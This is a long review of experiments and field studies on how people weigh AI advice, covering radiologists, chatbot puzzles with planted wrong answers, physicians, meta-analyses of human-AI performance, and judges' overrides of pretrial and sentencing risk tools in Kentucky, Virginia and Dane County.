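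The researchers also estimated how far the AI's prediction should have shifted each radiologist's probability, and how far it would have shifted if the radiologist had ignored the overlap. In this table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

| Where ignoring the overlap leads | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
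| In the right direction, and no further than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost nothing, which matches the flat average.

On average, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This is evidence against the explanation that they feared being sued, which might have led them to raise their estimates when the AI's were high but refuse to lower them when the AI's were low.

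The radiologists may have given the AI too little weight because they reasoned poorly or because they underestimated its accuracy, which would lead even someone who reasons perfectly to do the same. Agarwal and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Distrust seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the radiologists had seen the AI's test results and 50 example cases beforehand, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey at the end.

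Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, using one common finding as their main example. Even if missing that finding was extremely harmful, the best arrangement left about half of the cases to the AI alone and gave most of the others to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist who did see it. The AI dates from 2019, and the researchers say it is an open question whether their result applies to generative AI.

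Studies often find that people give advice too little weight. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. The participants adapted to the advisers but still made less use of the advice than they could have.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

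The radiologists had examined the X-ray and had their own estimate to start from. But a chatbot gives a finished answer, which someone can adopt without first forming a view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, meaning "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keep thinking about the rest.

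Their three experiments gave a total of 1,372 people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. About half of its answers were wrong.

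In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with a wrong answer | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The 80% excludes puzzles on which people didn't open the chatbot. With those included, people adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to give one. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the planted answers were wrong answers that people find tempting.

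The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because random assignment made the two groups comparable. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people left it closed, the loss on the puzzles where they opened it was about 27 points.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, though about half of its advice was wrong. People who happened to get more of the wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

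In the second experiment, half the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for those with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot's answer was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Hurried people were therefore still much more accurate with good advice than alone. The time limit didn't make people consult the chatbot more often. Some of the drop in accuracy came from puzzles people didn't finish in time, which the researchers counted as wrong.

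In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more cautious. Still, they solved only 46% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment combined money and feedback, so it can't show which mattered more.

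People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. This fits Shaw and Nave's idea of surrender, in which people stop thinking when an answer is available. But Shaw and Nave did not observe participants' thinking, and they counted any wrong answer that someone followed as surrender. That would include a participant who read the explanation, tried to check it and found it convincing. The results show overreliance under these conditions, and surrender is one possible explanation for it.

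### Giving up on "I don't know"

Someone who lacks the facts can often decline to decide, as when a doctor orders another test instead. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied how willing people are to do this when an AI offers an answer.

In the five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to invent them. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

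In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

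One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and it averaged 30 without the AI and 76 with it. Far fewer people wrote "I don't know" with the AI, and people who write that presumably report low confidence, but this can explain only a little of the rise. Even if everyone who wrote "I don't know" without the AI had reported zero confidence, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36.

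An experiment shows that accuracy alone understates the harm. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated from the other two figures.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 41 | 8 |
| Right | 27 | 16 |
| Wrong | 32 | 76 |

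With access to the AI, people gave 11 fewer right answers and 44 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one lost 10 cents, people without the AI would lose 50 cents over 100 questions and people with it would lose $6. People with access to the AI asked for its advice less often and got more answers right when they could lose money than when nothing was at stake. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

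In the last experiment, people were shown the advice whether they wanted it or not. With no money at stake, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. The effect therefore isn't limited to people who had already decided to answer and so asked for help.

These results look hard to reconcile with the finding that radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of its proper weight. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. A radiologist can move a slider a little, but someone naming a turtle's colour has to choose one. Suppose a person thinks two colours are equally likely, and the AI's support for one of them should multiply its odds by 6. If the person gives the AI as little weight as the radiologists did, the odds are multiplied by only 1.6, which raises the probability to 61%, and the person still picks the AI's colour. People can therefore accept advice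 often while giving it little weight. But light weighting can't easily explain an average confidence of 76, which suggests that many of the film participants gave the advice a good deal of weight.

Whether delegating to an AI is sensible depends on how accurate a person has reason to expect it to be. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that, and people accustomed to better models had reason to expect more accurate advice. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. The experiments show how people respond to a source that is nearly always wrong when they haven't been warned. Whether "I don't know" answers would become as rare with a system that is usually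 right remains untested, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Physicians with training in AI

Wrong advice also lowers the scores of doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources or both. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

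About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% for physicians with unaltered advice and 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the affected cases would be about 28 points.

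Every physician had access to AI advice, so the 14 points are the difference between physicians given flawed advice and those given good advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university seminar announcement, describes them as a loss relative to unassisted physicians, but the trial had no such group. Physicians with flawed advice may have done better than they would have alone. LUMS reports that in another trial by Qazi's team, physicians using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional resources scored 43%. Because that trial was separate, comparing its scores with these provides only weak evidence.

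The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. The training did not prevent the loss. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested an additional safeguard.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have had this effect. A doctor who hears a confident wrong diagnosis from a colleague will probably do worse too. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out because their study had no third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name. Research on moral advice gives the critics some support, although moral dilemmas are very different from diagnosis. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that LLMs and human advisers were equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas, even though participants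 rated the humans as more trustworthy.

If the critics are right, the trial is weak evidence for automation bias in the sense of accepting errors more readily from machines than from other sources. A hospital still needs to know how many wrong recommendations its doctors will miss, whatever the reason. It also needs to know whether the chatbot gives wrong information more often than colleagues and reference books do.

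Medical knowledge seems to give some protection against misleading AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

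Medical students are somewhere in between. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest. This partly fits the odds rule, under which someone with little evidence should move further towards good advice. But the students did not reliably distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice.

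### When it makes sense to follow the AI

Following an AI without checking can be a good policy if the system is usually right and checking is slow. Shaw and Nave accept this, and say that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. Their own figures show how much depends on the error rate. If q is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people with access to it would solve on average

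71.0q + 31.5(1−q) per cent.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Puzzles people would solve | Change from 45.8% without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.5% | −14.3 points |
| 36% | about 45.8% | none |
| 50% | 51.3% | +5.5 points |
| 80% | 63.1% | +17.3 points |
| 95% | 69.0% | +23.2 points |

People with the chatbot did slightly better overall than people without it, even though about half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. The average participant solved 46% of the puzzles alone, and copying the chatbot every time would have scored about 50%. By contrast, copying the film advice would have produced almost no right answers, while people without it got more than a quarter right.

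The table assumes that people would follow the chatbot equally often whatever its accuracy, which may not be true. Someone whose system fails once in a hundred cases has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who gets a wrong answer to every second puzzle, and might catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Experiments with many planted errors can measure how people respond to wrong advice in a short session. To estimate the harm in a clinic, researchers would also need the system's real error rate there and the share of those rarer errors that doctors notice. Finding out whether people with AI do better than the more accurate of the two alone requires averages over many experiments.

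People also follow AI advice on personal matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. Personal problems rarely have an agreed right answer, so we can't tell how many of the 75% were right to follow the advice, as we could in an experiment with planted errors.

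An AI system's good average record also doesn't justify ignoring a relevant fact missing from its data. Suppose an accurate AI estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The doctor then receives a laboratory result that is 40 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, and is independent of everything the AI used. The odds rise to 40 to 19, a probability of 68%. The AI's estimate was reasonable given the information it had, but a doctor who left the risk at 5% because the AI is usually right would make a serious mistake.

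## Whether people and AI together decide better than either alone

Radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions, while people solving puzzles with a chatbot did slightly better overall than people without one. Single experiments like these can't show what usually happens, so researchers combine the results of many in a meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues did this for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, and 74 met the requirements, which included reporting how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Those papers contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, each the result of one comparison.

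The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored 2.3 points below the comparison. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

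People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The typical result was therefore augmentation, meaning an improvement over people alone, without synergy, which would require beating both people alone and AI alone.

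Compared with the AI alone, people with AI had a g of +0.30, although the interval just included zero. This is compatible with the −0.23 relative to the better party, because the better party was not the same in every experiment. Suppose people score 60 and the AI 80 in one experiment, people score 80 and the AI 60 in another, and the pair scores 75 in both. The pair's average of 75 is higher than the average of 70 that people and the AI each get alone, but in each experiment the pair scores 5 points below the better party.

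The right comparison depends on the options available. If the law requires a judge to decide, a court needs to know only whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. A hospital that could let software clear normal X-rays without a radiologist also needs to know how well the software does alone. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many organisations overestimate the systems they already have, and recommended randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

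### Who was better to begin with

The average of −0.23 combines gains and losses. The table shows how the result against the better party varied.

| Group of results | Effect sizes | g against the better party |
|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 |
| – yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 |
| – choice among several categories | 180 | +0.11 |
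| – numerical estimates | 24 | −0.81 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing | 34 | +0.19 |

The figures for creation tasks and for choices among several categories are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The losses on yes-or-no answers are much clearer. Many AI-assisted decisions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to investigate a family or approve a loan.

Researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90% of the time, better than either alone.

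Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI would get 73 right and 27 wrong. If people had accepted 90% of its right answers, they would have kept about 66 of them. Their total was 69, so they would have corrected only about 3 of its mistakes, when they needed to correct 7 to match the AI's score. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes to get 90 right.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that a person working with a stronger AI can lose more right answers by overruling it, and people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. Both explanations could be true. Simple averaging of the two judgements can't fully explain the results, because an average could never beat the better party.

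### Whether participants could have done better

Much research has gone into showing people how confident an AI is or explaining its output, but neither made a reliable difference to synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that participants had little opportunity to find out when the AI was reliable. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that experiments typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases. Only 10 papers included outcome feedback, which means telling the decision-maker the right answer after each case.

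When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = +0.30), but it came from only 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations may help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true.

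None of the studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other feature, such as the type of task, and the direction of the result stayed the same. These checks can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

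Participants may also have started without information they needed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if an ideal reasoner with the same information could have found the best choice. The best choice is the one with the best expected result, so taking an umbrella when rain is 80% likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry.

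The main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. In a simplified version, the AI flags 80% of delayed flights and wrongly flags 20% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of delay, and participants should turn it down. If only 10% are delayed, 1,000 flights produce 80 correct flags and 180 false ones. A flagged flight then has a 31% chance of delay, and participants should book it. Without knowing how common delays are, even an ideal reasoner can't tell which situation applies, so the researchers have no grounds for calling participants overreliant when they follow the AI's warning.

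Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of those gave participants enough information in every condition to work out the best choice, and another 3 did so in some conditions.

This objection weakens the claim that people fell short because they reasoned badly. It doesn't overturn the −0.23 result, because a randomised experiment can still show whether people score higher or lower with AI, whatever they knew. In a hospital that gives its doctors equally incomplete information, the loss in performance would be just as real, but the remedy might be to tell them more about the tool and the patients.

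### What an average can hide

Even a correct average is a poor predictor of how a particular system will perform. In 44% of the 315 decision-task results that Vaccaro and colleagues scored by accuracy, the person and AI together beat whichever did better alone. Differences within a single experiment can matter just as much.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review 10 past intensive care cases. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated how concerned they were. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the rest. Depending on the experimental condition, participants worked without AI or with AI that gave a percentage risk of an emergency, notes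 highlighting relevant data, or both.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. In the most misleading cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Participants without AI had found some of these cases easy. People and the algorithm therefore had complementary strengths, but the misleading predictions cancelled the people's advantage. Adding the notes to the predictions made little difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), this was true even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction.

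The researchers chose cases to cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance, and most participants were students, so the percentages don't show how often such failures would happen on a ward. But if misleading predictions were rare, an average over ordinary patients could have hidden the problem.

Accuracy can even improve while the most serious errors increase. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are heading for an emergency.

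| | Nurses alone | Nurses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 98 | 42 |
| Patients judged correctly | 900 (90%) | 950 (95%) |

The AI halves the number of errors but quadruples the number of missed emergencies. If missing an emergency is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ward is worse off with the AI, even though an evaluator who reported only accuracy would recommend the AI.

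The same limitation can make a person look less useful than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth involving people who lower average accuracy, provided they prevent rare and very harmful mistakes. But we can't assume they will, since participants in the nursing experiment failed to catch the errors that mattered most.

Similar losses can go unnoticed in experiments that report synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed experiments from 2021 in which 1,621 people judged whether reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better on average than either people or the AI alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without advice. Berger and colleagues count these experiments among those that gave feedback, so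 feedback did not prevent the losses. As with the chatbot puzzles, more wrong answers from the AI could reduce or reverse the average gain.

Correct AI output may not help enough to offset the harm from incorrect output. In a trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

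### Whether the results hold for newer models

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The results showed signs of progress over the period. When people and AI together were compared with the better of the two alone, the average effect was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but close to zero for 2022 and 2023.

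Later experiments do not continue that trend. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out 8 unusual experiments reduced that loss to −0.20.

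Only 54 experiments allow a comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, because most experimenters never measured how the AI did alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company found no wrong averages or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. Errors could remain, especially in the agents' choice of papers. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026.

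Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In one experiment from the earlier review, the AI classified the images on which its estimated reliability was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. However, the link between dividing the work and better results is only a correlation across experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test.

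People who converse with a model can also do better than either would alone. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an LLM. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, while people working with GPT-4o did better than both. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% right alone, raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. Participants improved on questions that the model couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. A further analysis suggested that practice didn't explain the gain, even though participants always worked alone first.

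In the UK medical study, by contrast, people using GPT-4o did far worse than the model alone. Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice question already contains the information needed to answer it, while people in the medical study had to describe the symptoms themselves. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had did better when working with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

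There is less evidence on stronger models. The NOHARM study found the same pattern with GPT-5.4: physicians with access to the model did better than physicians alone, but no better than the model alone. As models improve, AI will probably outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks the earlier experiments found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

But an experiment that gives the person and the AI the same material can't measure what the person adds by knowing facts the AI lacks. Berger and colleagues report that all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings. Those results therefore provide little evidence about what people contribute when they can question a patient or hear a defendant's lawyer.

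## How human discretion over AI advice creates or reduces disparities

Discretion lets judges use facts that a risk tool lacks, but it also lets them follow the tool's advice more readily for one group of defendants than for another. A study that reports only average accuracy won't show this disparity.

### Equal advice with unequal results

Suppose a tool recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups, and judges override it at different rates.

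| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool recommends release | 700 | 700 |
| – judges detain anyway | 70 (10%) | 175 (25%) |
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 300 |
| – judges release anyway | 120 (40%) | 60 (20%) |
| Released in the end | 750 (75%) | 585 (58.5%) |

Let r be the share of defendants for whom the tool recommends release, h the share of those recommendations that judges turn into detention, and l the share of detention recommendations that judges turn into release. Then

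share released = r(1−h) + (1−r)l.

Because r is the same for both groups, the whole 16.5-point gap comes from the overrides. Judges override release recommendations more often for group B, which accounts for 10.5 points, and override detention recommendations more often for group A, which accounts for the other 6.

Judges overrode 19% of recommendations for group A and 23.5% for group B. Most overrides for group A favoured the defendant, while most for group B went against the defendant, so counting overrides alone would reveal little about the disparity.

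The table also doesn't show whether the tool widened the gap in release rates. If judges without the tool had released 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the tool would have narrowed the gap from 20 points to 16.5, despite the uneven overrides. If they had released 55% and 50%, the tool would have raised both groups' release rates but more than tripled the gap.

Unequal override rates don't prove prejudice, because judges may have relevant information that the tool lacks. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers who departed from a risk score narrowed a racial gap. To tell whether overrides are justified, researchers need to know what happened to the people affected.

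Laboratory experiments can supply those outcomes by using past cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe experiments by Green and Chen (2019), in which participants predicted reoffending with or without a risk assessment. Those who saw the assessment made more accurate predictions, though they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also wrongly predicted reoffending less often for both Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, however, the advice affected the two groups differently. Advice can therefore improve accuracy overall and for each group while still affecting the groups unequally. But the participants weren't judges, and their predictions didn't affect whether anyone was jailed.

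### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. Under the version introduced in March 2011, a defendant could get up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, and a previous failure to appear in court, a previous misdemeanour conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. Someone with all four had 13 points, the highest score that counted as moderate risk. One more point, such as for having no verified means of support, made the defendant high risk. Judges saw the risk level but not the score.

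In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), about 90% of cases in the preceding months were low or moderate risk, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of them.

The law did not change how risk was calculated, so it was possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares decisions before and after the law, using high-risk cases as a control. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, and by about 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

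These figures overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already been using risk levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results suggested that they had done so in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily have identified these defendants as low risk without an algorithm.

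Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. The mistake is visible if a released defendant commits a crime, while needless bail goes unnoticed. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Suppose a judge considers a visible failure 10 times as bad as needless bail. The judge will waive bail only if the risk of misconduct is below about 10%. If the recommendation removes half the blame, a failure is only 5 times as bad, and the limit rises to about 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk would now avoid money bail, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

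Albright didn't measure blame directly, and judges may also have complied because they thought the legislature had the right to set the policy. Either explanation fits better than the idea that judges learned something new about defendants' risk. Albright also cites Hausman (2024) on US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the authorities removed release recommendations. The risk predictions changed at the same time, though, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of recommendations alone.

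Recommendations that encourage leniency can widen disparities if judges apply them unevenly. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes earlier research in Kentucky, which found that judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities in pretrial release grew.

According to Pruss, the tool did not ultimately increase the number of releases. This seems to conflict with Albright's results, but Albright counted decisions to waive money bail. Some defendants whose bail was waived might otherwise have paid it and gone home, so lenient decisions can rise much more than releases do.

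If Albright is right about blame, fear of it could also help explain the racial difference. Judges who expect more criticism when a Black defendant they released reoffends would need more protection from blame before taking that risk. The override rates fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that judges overestimated how dangerous Black defendants were.

### Sentencing in Virginia

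Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders who could be diverted from prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied its use and found, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that judges often departed from its advice. An offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while race was associated with longer sentences for Black offenders.

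In Virginia, judges' discretion over a risk tool's advice helped young defendants but harmed Black defendants. Risk tools usually treat youth as a sign of higher risk. A similar tool in Pennsylvania gives 5 points to people under 21 and none to those over 49. According to Pruss, young people in Virginia would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool, but judges prevented much of this by departing from it. Judges also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score.

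Judges passing sentence consider more than risk. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. That reasoning could justify leniency towards the young, but it's much harder to see how it could justify longer sentences for Black offenders, unless their crimes differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias as a possible cause.

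Leniency towards married or employed offenders can also produce a racial gap without any judge considering race. If one racial group has a higher unemployment rate, a smaller share of its members will benefit when judges are more lenient towards people with jobs.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that judges who consistently followed the diversion advice would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation may underestimate the increase in reoffending, because they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

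### The Dane County trial

Researchers studying Kentucky and Virginia had to infer the effect of the advice from records. In Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Ben-Michael and colleagues published counts for 1,891 cases, showing how often the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it.

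| | Judge had not seen the PSA | Judge had seen the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends signature bond, judge sets cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommends cash bail, judge gives signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All cases in which the judge sets cash bail | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the PSA moved the judge's decisions slightly closer to its recommendations, sometimes toward cash bail and sometimes away from it. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the judge set cash bail about as often as before.

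The PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rates, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female arrestees. This is the best evidence from any court that a risk tool can be used without widening racial disparities, but it comes from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases. Only 21% of the arrestees were women, about 400 people split between the trial's two arms, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect on women.

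The PSA might well have created a disparity if it had replaced the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. The judge rejected almost half of the PSA's cash-bail recommendations, which probably spared some of these people. The researchers also gave Llama 3 the same data, and it too was harsher than the judge.

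Whether the judge or the PSA is better depends partly on how bad needless bail is compared with wrongly giving someone a signature bond. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad. For new violent crimes, the evidence clearly favours the judge even if needless bail is only about a third as bad. Many people would consider a violent crime far more than three times as bad as needless bail, and for them the comparison is inconclusive.

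### What the reviews add

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite two systematic reviews of studies on risk tools. One, by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), combined 22 observational studies and found that tools were associated with less imprisonment, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 40% of defendants would be imprisoned without a tool, that ratio implies about 30% with one. A fall of that size would matter a great deal to a prison system, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it small. The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern than the size of the reduction, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For instance, courts that adopt a risk tool may also be trying to reduce imprisonment in other ways.

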